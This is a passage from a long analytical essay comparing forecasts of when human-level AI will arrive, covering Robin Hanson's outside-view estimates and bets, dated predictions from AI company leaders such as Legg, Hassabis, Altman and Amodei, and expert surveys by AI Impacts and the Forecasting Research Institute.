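The dates of those nine answers matter more than the totals. All three reports of a steady pace came in 2012. The four reports of acceleration came between 2014 and 2016, and three of those researchers said the acceleration had begun only in the previous few years. Deep learning was spreading through the field at the time, so Hanson may have started his survey just before the pace changed.

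This kind of calculation can be badly wrong even when growth is steady. If $1,000 grows at 10% a year, it takes about 48 years to reach $100,000, a tenth of the way to $1 million. Someone extending that progress in a straight line would expect reaching $1 million to take about 480 years in total, but it takes 72. The computing power available to AI research has also grown exponentially. If progress depends on that growth, a researcher who reports 5% progress may be much closer to the end than a straight-line projection would indicate.

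The calculation also treats subfields as independent, and McCluskey objects that success in one may help others. Language models largely support his objection. The same kind of neural network now translates, writes programs and proves theorems, tasks that separate groups of specialists worked on in 1992.

Hanson replies that intelligence consists of many specialised tools, so no single discovery is likely to provide most of it. He told AI Impacts that innovation is rarely "lumpy", meaning that it usually comes in many small steps rather than a few large ones. For example, the most-cited papers in any academic field receive only a small share of its citations, and the best locomotives have improved fairly smoothly since about 1800. He admitted that AlphaGo was a lump, but said it was no bigger than others in seventy years of computing.

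Lumpiness affects how likely AI is to arrive unexpectedly early. If AI depended on a single discovery that was equally likely in any year, an average wait of 200 years would mean a 0.5% chance that it arrives next year. If it depends on thousands of small steps, the wait will be close to 200 years and that chance is practically zero. This reasoning works only if the estimate of the remaining research is roughly right, and Hanson agrees that nobody knows exactly how much remains. He said that examples of a single innovation greatly improving a system could change his view of intelligence.

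### Why he expected brain emulations first

If ordinary AI research needs two to four centuries, the next economic era can begin within a century only if something else starts it. Hanson's candidate is the brain emulation, or "em", a working copy of a particular person's brain. To make one, engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, model how each type of cell behaves and run the whole model on a computer. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he describes the society that ems might create within roughly a century.

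Emulation would avoid the main difficulty in Kurzweil's plan to reverse-engineer the brain, because a copy could work without anyone understanding how it thinks. A person can likewise move a program to a new computer without reading its code. This advantage is large if Hanson is right that the mind contains thousands of separate tools, but much smaller if one general method could learn most of them from data, as language models seem to do.

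Hanson also thinks ems would make ordinary AI arrive sooner. In his example, ordinary AI is three centuries away, or twenty doublings of the economy at fifteen years each. Ems arrive halfway through, and if their economy doubles every month, the remaining ten doublings take ten months instead of 150 years. The example depends on his belief that innovation keeps pace with the size of the economy, so that AI research progresses with each doubling, however long it takes.

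The same belief later gave him a reason for pessimism. In his post on innovation, he expects world population to peak in about thirty years and then fall, shrinking the economy and slowing innovation almost to a halt, plausibly for centuries. If the economy has been doubling every *D* years and then halves every *H* years, all the innovation after the peak adds up to what would have taken this many years at the old pace:

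*D* × log₂(1 + *H*/*D*)

With a doubling time of 23.9 years and a halving time of 60, that is about 43 years' worth of innovation. Adding the thirty years before the peak gives 73, and other plausible birth rates give 58 to 92. Hanson thought it would be "quite a challenge" to reach human-level AI before this innovation ran out. He estimated that ordinary AI research moves 5% to 10% of the way there every twenty years. At that rate it would miss the deadline by around a century or more, and the world would have to wait for population and innovation to recover.

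### His bets and his current view

Hanson is more willing than Musk to bet on his forecasts. In 2014 Musk warned that something seriously dangerous could happen with AI within five years, or ten at most. In *AI Boom Bet Offers*, Hanson (2014) reasoned that if software were about to take over many jobs, companies would buy far more computers. Computer and electronics hardware made up 1.56% of the US economy in 2012. Hanson offered odds of 20 to 1 that the figure would not rise above 5% by 2025, and one person accepted the bet, for $50.

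He also staked $1,200 against $100 from the blogger Chris Hallquist that workers' share of US income, then 58%, would not fall below 40% by 2025. On 1 January 2025 Hanson announced that he had won, but that Hallquist was "nowhere to be found". The win is weak evidence about 2150, because someone who gave such a fall a 10% chance would have been right to accept Hanson's odds and would still have expected to lose nine times out of ten.

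In his magazine piece, written when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, Hanson gave 2150 as his median date for human-level AI. He was "pretty sure" that it would not come within thirty years, and offered to bet on that too. He still thought an emulation was slightly more likely than a language model to reach human level first. In a 2023 interview with Richard Hanania, introduced in Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, he put the chance of a rapid AI takeoff ending the world below 1%. He gave no new date when he claimed his winnings in January 2025, and it is unclear whether he has revised his median since the magazine piece.

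### How his expectations compare with AI in December 2026

Language is the clearest test of Hanson's method, because two of his experts gave figures for it. If progress stays steady, Cardie's answer implies human-level ability in 2093 and Kautz's implies 2196. Jones and Bergen found in 2025 that, after five-minute conversations, people picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the actual human. Small talk is only part of what people do with language, but language models now also translate and write programs, so it's hard to believe that the subfield still has most of a century to go.

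Robotics has stayed much closer to the expectations of Hanson's experts. Dollar reported less than 1% progress on grasping in twenty years, and Brooks's 2026 estimate of humanoid robots' productivity was similarly low. Hanson can't use this to defend his forecast of 2150, however, because the magazine asked when a machine would match most people in every "learning, reasoning, or intellectual domain", which excludes physical skills such as grasping.

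Scott Aaronson, who had doubted that Kurzweil could know even the right decade, now thinks the Singularity has begun but is "wildly unevenly distributed". Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes him as saying that he still unloads his own dishwasher but doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that he would be very surprised to hear any broadly experienced AI researcher say that the field was almost there, but Hassabis now comes close to saying that.

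Hanson's own test is to compare how much the world economy pays for work by people, machines, computers and AI. He says the time to worry about displacement will come when AI's share is high. When he wrote, it was very low and rising very slowly. But this measure can understate AI's effect, and could do so more as AI gets cheaper. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what 35 did when he ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, though many former colleagues disagree. If the council kept ten people and bought its AI for the price of one salary, AI would replace 25 people but account for only one-eleventh of the council's spending on staff and AI.

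A sudden rise in economic growth would be easier to notice, and five people have bet on whether one will happen. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms they agreed in August. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if US output per person, after inflation, rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person win if it doesn't. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%. At 15% a year, output per person would double in about five years, far slower than the doubling every few weeks that Hanson's preferred model gives for the next era.

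## Dates given by the heads of AI companies

Robin Hanson's outside view ignores the details of current AI systems. The heads of AI companies know those details best, including unpublished ones, and most of them expect AGI within about three years or think it is already here. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google. Sam Altman runs OpenAI and Dario Amodei runs Anthropic. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips these companies use, and Masayoshi Son runs SoftBank, which invests in AI.

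| Speaker | When | What AI would do | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | 2023 and December 2025 | Typical human mental tasks | 50% by 2028 |
| Legg | November 2026 | The same | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | 2025 | AGI | 2030 to 2035 |
| Hassabis | June 2026 | AGI | 2029 to 2031 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | The full range of human cognition | 2028 to 2029 |
| Altman | September 2024 | Superintelligence | Possibly in "a few thousand days" |
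| Altman | August 2026 | An internal system he would call AGI | End of 2026 |
| Amodei | October 2024 | "Powerful AI" | As early as 2026 |
| Amodei | January 2025 | Beat almost all humans at almost everything | 2026 or 2027 |
| Amodei | January 2026 | "Powerful AI" | In "much less than 5 years" |
| Huang | March 2024 | Pass any test people take | Within five years |
| Huang | September 2026 | AGI, undefined | Already here |
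| Son | October 2023 | Be ten times as intelligent as all humanity | Within ten years |
| Son | June 2024 | Be 10,000 times as intelligent as people | Within ten years |

### How Shane Legg arrived at 2028

Legg formed his forecast around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, as he explained in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*). He accepted two of the book's claims, that computing power and the world's stock of data would both grow exponentially for decades. He then reasoned roughly as follows:

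1. The more computing power and data there are, the more an algorithm that can exploit them is worth, so researchers will look harder for one.
2. A better algorithm makes computing power and data more valuable in turn, which attracts more investment in all three.
3. During the 2020s, developers will be able to train a model on far more data than a person takes in over a lifetime.
4. Big advances will follow and eventually lead to AGI.

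The first three steps describe the rise of language models well, and Legg worked them out two decades in advance. The fourth is a guess, because his argument gives no basis for estimating how long AGI should take once a model has had more than a lifetime's data. Legg started from Kurzweil's curves, and Goertzel partly did too, so the three men's agreement on 2028 or 2029 is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be.

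By December 2009, Legg had added evidence from hardware and brain science. In the blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) predicted that the fastest supercomputer would perform about 10^18 calculations per second by 2020. The record in 2020 was a little under half of that, and a machine passed the mark in 2022. Legg concluded in the post that the main obstacle was now finding the right algorithms rather than computing power.

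Neuroscience encouraged Legg about the algorithms. The brain appears to learn from rewards by a method computer scientists already used, adjusting its expectations when events turn out better or worse than predicted. He called the cortex "the really tough nut to crack". He expected neuroscientists to be little help with it for at least five years, and guessed that machine-learning researchers would build a substitute within ten years. Language models are arguably such a substitute, so Legg predicted where the software would come from better than Kurzweil, who expected it to come from reverse-engineering the brain.

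Legg was 90% confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. In the comments, Carl Shulman objected that to be so confident, Legg needed to explain why equally knowledgeable people disagreed, such as the MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum. Legg replied that very few people followed both neuroscience and AGI, and that those he had asked gave similar dates, though he admitted he might have picked people who thought as he did.

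### A fixed year and a changing forecast

Fortune (2025) reported that Legg had for decades given 2028 as his median, which is not quite right. Before 2009 he simply predicted 2025. In the 2009 post, 2025 became his modal date, and 2028 was his mean, the average of all possible dates weighted by their probability. In 2011 he repeated both figures and described his forecast as log-normal, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates. The median of such a curve falls between the mode and the mean. Counting from the start of 2012, the mode is 13 years away and the mean 16, and σ measures the spread:

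σ² = ⅔ × ln(16 ÷ 13) ≈ 0.138

median = 16 × e^(−σ²/2) ≈ 14.9 years

Legg's curve therefore gave a 50% chance of AGI by about the end of 2026. Each year that passes without AGI should move that date later, unless progress gives him a reason to be more confident. The next table compares the chances he later gave with those the 2011 curve implies after excluding the years that passed without AGI. In the table, "by 2028" means by the end of that year, because he joked to Patel that people would tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong.

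| When Legg spoke | Deadline | Chance he gave | Chance on his 2011 curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | End of 2028 | 50% | About 51% |
| December 2025 | End of 2028 | 50% | About 36% |
| November 2026 | End of 2027 | 65% | About 15% |

In 2023 Shane Legg's forecast still matched his old curve almost exactly. He has since become much more optimistic than that curve, though the year he names has hardly changed. The November figure comes from Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg called 65% provisional and was firm only that the chance was above 50%.

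### What counts as Minimal AGI

Legg's forecast is for what he calls minimal AGI, meaning AI that can do every mental task we would ordinarily expect of a person. He explained the term in *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), an episode of Google DeepMind's podcast. If the bar were lower, the AI would still fail at things we expect of people, and if it were much higher, many people would not meet it.

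Legg would test for minimal AGI in two stages. First, the AI attempts thousands of mental tasks for which typical human performance is known, and a single failure disqualifies it. Then a team spends a month or two looking for any ordinary mental task that it can't do, and may look inside the system to find one. If the team finds nothing, Legg would call the AI a minimal AGI for practical purposes.

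This standard is higher than the word "minimal" suggests. Most people are worse than typical at something, such as reading maps or remembering names, so an AI that met the standard would be more consistently competent than almost anyone.

In 2023 Legg, like Goertzel, thought language models lacked lasting memory, such as a person's ability to hear a name once and recall it the next day. In December 2025 he still considered learning on the job a weakness, along with visual reasoning. Models struggled to judge which of two cars was bigger when one was further away, or to count the lines meeting at a point in a diagram. He saw no fundamental obstacle on either occasion. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that, as of September 2026, Legg still considered it premature to declare AGI.

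Legg reserves "full AGI" for a system that can do everything human minds can, including inventing theories in physics and composing great symphonies. In December 2025 he expected it to arrive three to six years after minimal AGI, which would mean roughly 2031 to 2034.

### Demis Hassabis and the physics of 1911

Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean something close to Legg's full AGI, but his date is now earlier than Legg's. His estimate of two to three years, counted from October 2026, puts AGI between late 2028 and late 2029.

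How quickly Hassabis moved to that date is unclear. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) says that he for a long time forecast five to ten years, then shortened this to three to five early in 2026. According to The Paper's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), he said in April that AGI was very likely within five years, and in June that it was three to five years away, give or take a year. But a forum post from late 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, already quotes him saying "probably three to five years away", just after he explained that AI was still far from being able to invent a game like Go.

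The Paper links his new confidence partly to Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he runs, which plans to apply for its first human trial by the end of 2026. The company grew out of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Isomorphic's plans are a poor reason to predict an earlier date for AGI, because Legg told Patel that projects like AlphaFold were "not really feeding into AGI".

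Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein test". Developers would train an AI only on what people knew in 1911, then see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. 程 describes a harder version with a cutoff of 1901, in which the AI must produce Einstein's discoveries of 1905, including special relativity and *E* = *mc*².

The choice of cutoff year matters a great deal. By 1911, Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit drifted in a way Newton's theory couldn't explain. An AI with a 1911 cutoff would have most of the pieces of general relativity and would need to work out how they fit together.

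Either version would be hard to run fairly. Developers train language models on trillions of words, and far less text survives from before 1911, so an AI might fail for lack of data rather than lack of intelligence. It might also pass only because a modern preface in one scanned book revealed later discoveries. The wording of the question could give away part of the answer too, since Einstein had to work out for himself which problem was worth solving.

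Almost nobody could pass this test, so it suits a definition that includes the greatest human achievements. But it is a poor test of breadth, because an AI could rediscover general relativity and still be unable to plan a week's meals, and so fail Legg's easier milestone.

### Sam Altman on superintelligence

Altman has given dates for superintelligence more readily than for AGI. In 2023, OpenAI thought superintelligence was conceivable within ten years. In his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, Altman wrote that it might be "a few thousand days" away. Three thousand days from then is December 2032.

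In September 2026, Sam Altman said that a year earlier he had not expected a short path to superintelligence. But in *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. The two statements are compatible if "close" meant most of a decade, but few readers would have read it that way. Either the essay made superintelligence sound nearer than he believed, or he now remembers his expectations as more cautious than they were.

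In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss, which is a little harsh given the "might". That August he called AGI "not a super useful term", but he still used the term a year later. He told *Time* that OpenAI was "not quite yet" there, but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, which is less than a month away.

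### Dario Amodei's "powerful AI"

Amodei avoids the term AGI because he finds it imprecise and loaded with science-fiction associations. "Machines of Loving Grace", his October 2024 essay, instead describes "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields and could work alone for days or weeks on anything a person could do at a computer. It would run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls these copies a "country of geniuses in a data centre".

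Powerful AI and minimal AGI are different targets, and an AI could reach either one first. A system that designed new drugs but miscounted the lines in a diagram could be powerful AI but not minimal AGI. A system that did every mental task only as well as an ordinary person would be minimal AGI, but it wouldn't have the genius-level ability that powerful AI requires.

Amodei's dates have become vaguer. In January 2025 he thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A year later he suspected that powerful AI would arrive in "much less than 5 years". More than a year remains before the first forecast expires, and the second could still be right if powerful AI arrived well after 2027.

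In March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger grades the prediction as missed, and the forum post about Hassabis says it was untrue even at Anthropic. In October 2025, Amodei maintained that it had come true inside the company. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so he was right about the direction but too early for the industry as a whole. That fits Todd’s (2026) finding in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that what company leaders expected in six months typically took six to 18.

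AI's share of the code can also be larger than its share of a programmer's work. If an engineer spends 30% of the week typing code and AI does 90% of that typing, it does 27% of the week's work. The engineer still has to decide what to build and check that it works.

### Jensen Huang and Masayoshi Son

In March 2024 Huang said that within five years AI would do well on any test people take, and that AGI would arrive by then if defined that way. He was less willing to give a date for other definitions. AI Forecast Ledger rates the claim that AI will pass every human test by 2029 as on track.

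Huang declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, but he didn't define it. OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that come without instructions. The AGI Society adds that the model scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. Results like these support Huang's claim if AGI means passing tests, but they don't meet Legg's standard, under which a single ordinary task that the AI can't do refutes the claim.

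Son brought his date forward but also weakened his definition of AGI. In October 2023 he expected AGI within ten years and described it as ten times as intelligent as all of humanity combined. By June 2024 he expected it in three to five years, but now meant AI between one and ten times as intelligent as a person. He used "artificial superintelligence" for AI 10,000 times as intelligent, which he expected within ten years. Nobody has a unit for measuring such multiples, so others cannot check his forecasts.

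### What company leaders know that outsiders don't

Company leaders see models months before the public does. They also know which experiments failed, how much computing power is on order and what their researchers will try next. When Patel asked whether DeepMind was training its new models differently from its rivals, Legg said that he couldn't say much.

Knowledge of unreleased models is most useful for short-term forecasts. Someone who has already used a model due for release next spring can predict well what AI will be able to do then, but a forecast for 2029 depends on research that nobody has done yet. Legg recognised this in 2023, answering "I don't know" when Patel asked him what the most likely cause would be if AGI hadn't arrived by 2029.

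Leaders also influence when AGI arrives. In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Legg said that slowing the release of the most advanced models was "worth considering". If the companies slowed down, AGI might arrive later than either man expects, even if both had judged the technology correctly.

Outsiders can check some of what these companies report. A mathematician can verify a proof without access to the model that found it, and anyone can test a model after its release. Claims about how much code AI writes inside a company are harder to check, because the company does the counting. It will be even harder to check whether Altman meets his deadline, because it concerns an internal system and he will decide whether to call it AGI. Outsiders could use Legg's test to challenge such a claim, but only if the company let them examine the model.

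## What surveys of experts say

Experts in surveys typically expect human-level AI around the middle of the century, about twenty years later than Kurzweil, Goertzel and most of the company heads do. Unlike most of the forecasters discussed so far, few of them have a book, a bet or a company that depends on their forecast.

That typical date also appears in an older poll of experts, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), first published in a short version in 2014. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by some point between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 2050, assuming AGI comes before 2100. The two surveys define their milestones differently, so the match is partly luck.

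### Who answers the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, the largest of the four. The team wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year, about 20,000 people, and 2,778 took part.

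AI Impacts puts the response rate at 15%, which would bias the results if the people who replied thought differently from those who didn't. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains how the team tried to prevent this. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", many respondents received $50, and the team looked up details of people who had not replied to compare the two groups. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and they expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than everyone else. A perfectly representative sample would therefore have given a slightly earlier date.

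*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the concern that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. This was a serious problem for Goertzel's survey of 21 people at his own conference. It is a smaller problem when the organisers invite every author they can find, although people who publish in AI have already committed their careers to it and may be optimistic for that reason.

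### How thousands of answers became one date

Each respondent gave three points instead of a single year, such as a 10% chance within five years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The survey team fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. For high-level machine intelligence, that average reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

In AI Impacts' 2016 survey of AI researchers, the average forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061. That date moved to 2060 in the 2022 survey and to 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys. AI Impacts also widened its sample from two publication venues to six in 2023, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion. If the date can move by 13 years in a single year, it is uncertain by at least that much.

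Averaging can also produce a forecast that nobody holds. Suppose five researchers put the chance of a milestone by 2100 at 0%, 0%, 5%, 95% and 100%. The average is 40%, but none of them gave a figure near that. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and found this pattern in the answers about full automation of labour. For 2080 and 2100, one large group gave probabilities near zero and another near 100%.

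Averaging the years instead of the probabilities works even worse. When respondents named the year by which full automation of labor (FAOL) would have a 50% chance of happening, their mean answer was about 784,000 years away, because a few people gave enormous numbers.

Adamczewski used the median researcher's probability for each year, and combined the answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) into one forecast. It gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean, but is much surer that a survey should show how far its respondents disagree. The middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%.

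The researchers don't seem to know how much their forecasts differ. When AI Impacts asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, only 10% answered "a lot".

### Tasks and occupations

In the 2023 survey, even odds of FAOL came in 2116, 69 years after even odds of HLMI, although occupations are made up of tasks. AI Impacts decided at random who would answer which question, so differences between the two groups of people are very unlikely to explain the gap. Grace and colleagues consider several other explanations:

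- Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Before the FAOL question, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job that might be among the last to go.
- People may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
- They may have estimated when employers would start using the machines, although the question told them to consider only whether it would be feasible.

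The first explanation could account for a 69-year gap only if many respondents expected something to cripple science for decades. The second is more plausible, because thinking about a particular job reminds people of its difficult parts. When respondents named a job that would be among the last to go, they most often chose one in computing and mathematics, which received 91 answers, compared with 56 for doctors, nurses and other healthcare practitioners. The respondents were AI researchers, so they knew the difficult parts of computing best.

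Workers in general show a similar pattern. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey published by Anthropic, found that 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Some of the workers who don't expect this may be right, since an AI that can make a Nobel-level discovery may still be unable to do manual work such as fitting a kitchen, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

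The 2023 respondents' date for HLMI conflicts with their forecasts for individual tasks. As Mowshowitz points out in *AI Impacts Survey*, "every task" is a very high bar, and it includes physical tasks as well as intellectual ones. The respondents also gave dates for 39 separate tasks, and they put even odds on AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by 2050. That is three years after their date for machines being better than people at everything. The most likely explanation is that many respondents read HLMI as something looser, such as AI that is better than people at most things, and never checked their date against the hardest tasks it covers.

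According to Adamczewski, reports of the survey have mentioned the result for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) far more often than the one for full automation of labor (FAOL), so the public has mostly heard the earlier date.

### Years and probabilities

AI Impacts also varied how it asked the question. It gave half of the respondents three probabilities and asked for the years, and gave the other half three years and asked for the probabilities. The table shows the median answers from 2023.

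| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

The typical researcher who supplied years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. The typical researcher who supplied probabilities gave it a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40. The averaged curves also differ by a factor of two, reaching 50% after 17 years (2040) in the first group and 34 years (2057) in the second. The headline date of 2047 weights both groups equally, which is a reasonable compromise because nobody knows which form of the question produces better forecasts.

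The cause of the difference is also unknown. Respondents who are offered 10, 20 and 40 years may infer that 40 years is a normal time to wait, whereas people who choose their own years get no such hint.

Researchers' forecasts for the full automation of labor (FAOL) have moved earlier over time. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 survey, the median researcher gave FAOL a 10% chance of arriving within 50 years, a 50% chance within 100 and a 90% chance within 200.

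Kurzweil's and Robin Hanson's forecasts look less unusual beside these answers than beside the headline dates. Among researchers who supplied years for HLMI, about 15% expected even odds of it by 2030. The averaged forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 20% by 2031, so the chance by Kurzweil's date of 2029 was roughly 15%, even though HLMI includes physical work and his milestone doesn't.

Robin Hanson's median of 2150 was 127 years away at the time of the survey. That makes him an outlier on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), since 85% of respondents who supplied years expected a 50% chance of it within 50 years. His forecast is not unusual for full automation of labor (FAOL), where the median answer was 70 years and about 15% of respondents said 200 or more. How extreme a forecast looks therefore depends on which question it is compared with.

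### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* again reports answers from people who had published at top AI venues. Its subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that researchers' forecasts for advanced AI had again moved earlier.

The experts' median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like those of the Millennium Prize was about 2054, according to Todd, slightly later than the previous year's estimate of 2050. The forecast came out in the same month that OpenAI disclosed its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

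Someone who saw the survey's results in September 2026 might have mistaken them for current opinion, because the respondents had answered 21 months earlier, before GPT-4.5 passed its five-minute Turing test.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this delay by questioning a standing panel every month that includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy researchers. It puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, who have proven records in forecasting tournaments. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute wanted to learn what these groups believe and why.

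In the eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists first gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it did. Under the institute's definition, AGI must outdo strong professionals and be on sale, so the internal system Altman expects by the end of 2026 would not count until OpenAI released it.

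| Group | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Median year, if before 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 80% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 2047 |

Because the date of 2050 is conditional, the experts' overall even odds come later. To find that year, let *p* be the probability that AGI has arrived by a certain year, assuming it arrives before 2100. The overall chance is 0.8 × *p*, so:

0.8 × *p* = 0.5

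*p* = 0.625

The experts' *p* is 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065. The figure of 62.5% is exactly halfway between them, so on a straight line it falls halfway through those 15 years:

2050 + 7.5 = 2057.5

The experts' true median is therefore around 2057 or 2058. It could be a year or so earlier, because the probability in such forecasts usually rises quickly at first and then flattens out, so it reaches 62.5% sooner than it would along a straight line. The superforecasters' overall median is about 2054 or 2055 if their answers are spread out like the experts'.

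A larger uncertainty comes from combining the median probability with the median year, since the two may come from different panelists. If one panelist gave 90% and 2060, another 80% and 2040, and a third 50% and 2050, the medians would be 80% and 2050, though no panelist gave both. Only the individual answers would show when the typical panelist thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, and for anyone who gives it less than a 50% chance before 2100, there is no such date this century.

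The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its panel monthly, so it can also track whether people change their minds. In the first round, in the summer of 2025, panelists rated how much AI would matter by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The institute repeated the question nine months later. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of these participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

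In the later round, experts gave Level 10 an average probability of 11% by 2040. Their answers about AGI imply about a 20% chance that it arrives by then, so many of them seem to think AI could do nearly all office work better than a good professional without changing the world as much as humans did.

### The disputed scenario question

In its first round, the panel also considered three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and can make a three-minute song as good as a major label's. In the rapid scenario, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cures for cancer.

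The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance. In November 2025 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”*, pointed out that the experts had instead predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. Predicting that a candidate will get 55% of the votes is not the same as giving her a 55% chance of winning. Similarly, an expert could predict a 23% vote for rapid progress while being certain that most of the panel would choose something else.

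One of the institute's researchers defended the method, arguing that asking people to predict the panel's later verdict makes it easier to reward accurate answers when a question has no clear factual outcome. But a predicted vote share still isn't a probability, and in December 2025 the institute changed its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that reality most closely matches the rapid scenario. It made the same change to its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

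The 2026 question about AGI doesn't have this flaw. It also depends on the panel's verdict, but it asks for the probability that more than half will agree, which is a real probability of a definite event.

The critic's other complaint was that even the slow scenario involved a great deal of progress. It had simple household robots by 2030, while the critic cited users of the forecasting site Metaculus, who in December 2025 did not expect household robots that could do various chores until mid-2032. With no slower option, panelists might have taken the slow scenario as the minimum and shifted all their answers upwards. The institute's researcher replied that anyone who expected less progress could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

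The slow scenario has proved too slow on mathematics. Under it, AI would still "rarely produce novel and feasible solutions to difficult problems" at the end of 2030, but AI had solved two Millennium Prize problems by the end of November 2026. That doesn't refute the complaint, because a badly designed question can still lead people towards the right answer.

Wording can greatly change people's estimates of small probabilities. In a 2023 survey by the institute, described in the same post, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. Those who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, gave 1 in 15 million. Dates for AGI are less sensitive to wording, but the AI Impacts results show that it can still move them by decades.

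### Whom the surveys ask, and about what

Survey results also depend on who is asked. Sacher and colleagues report that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by then.

Anthropic's staff use the most advanced models every day, and 59% of them report that AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. They may have seen something that other people haven't yet. But people who expect AI to advance quickly are also more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and the survey can't separate the two effects. The same doubt applies to the company heads.

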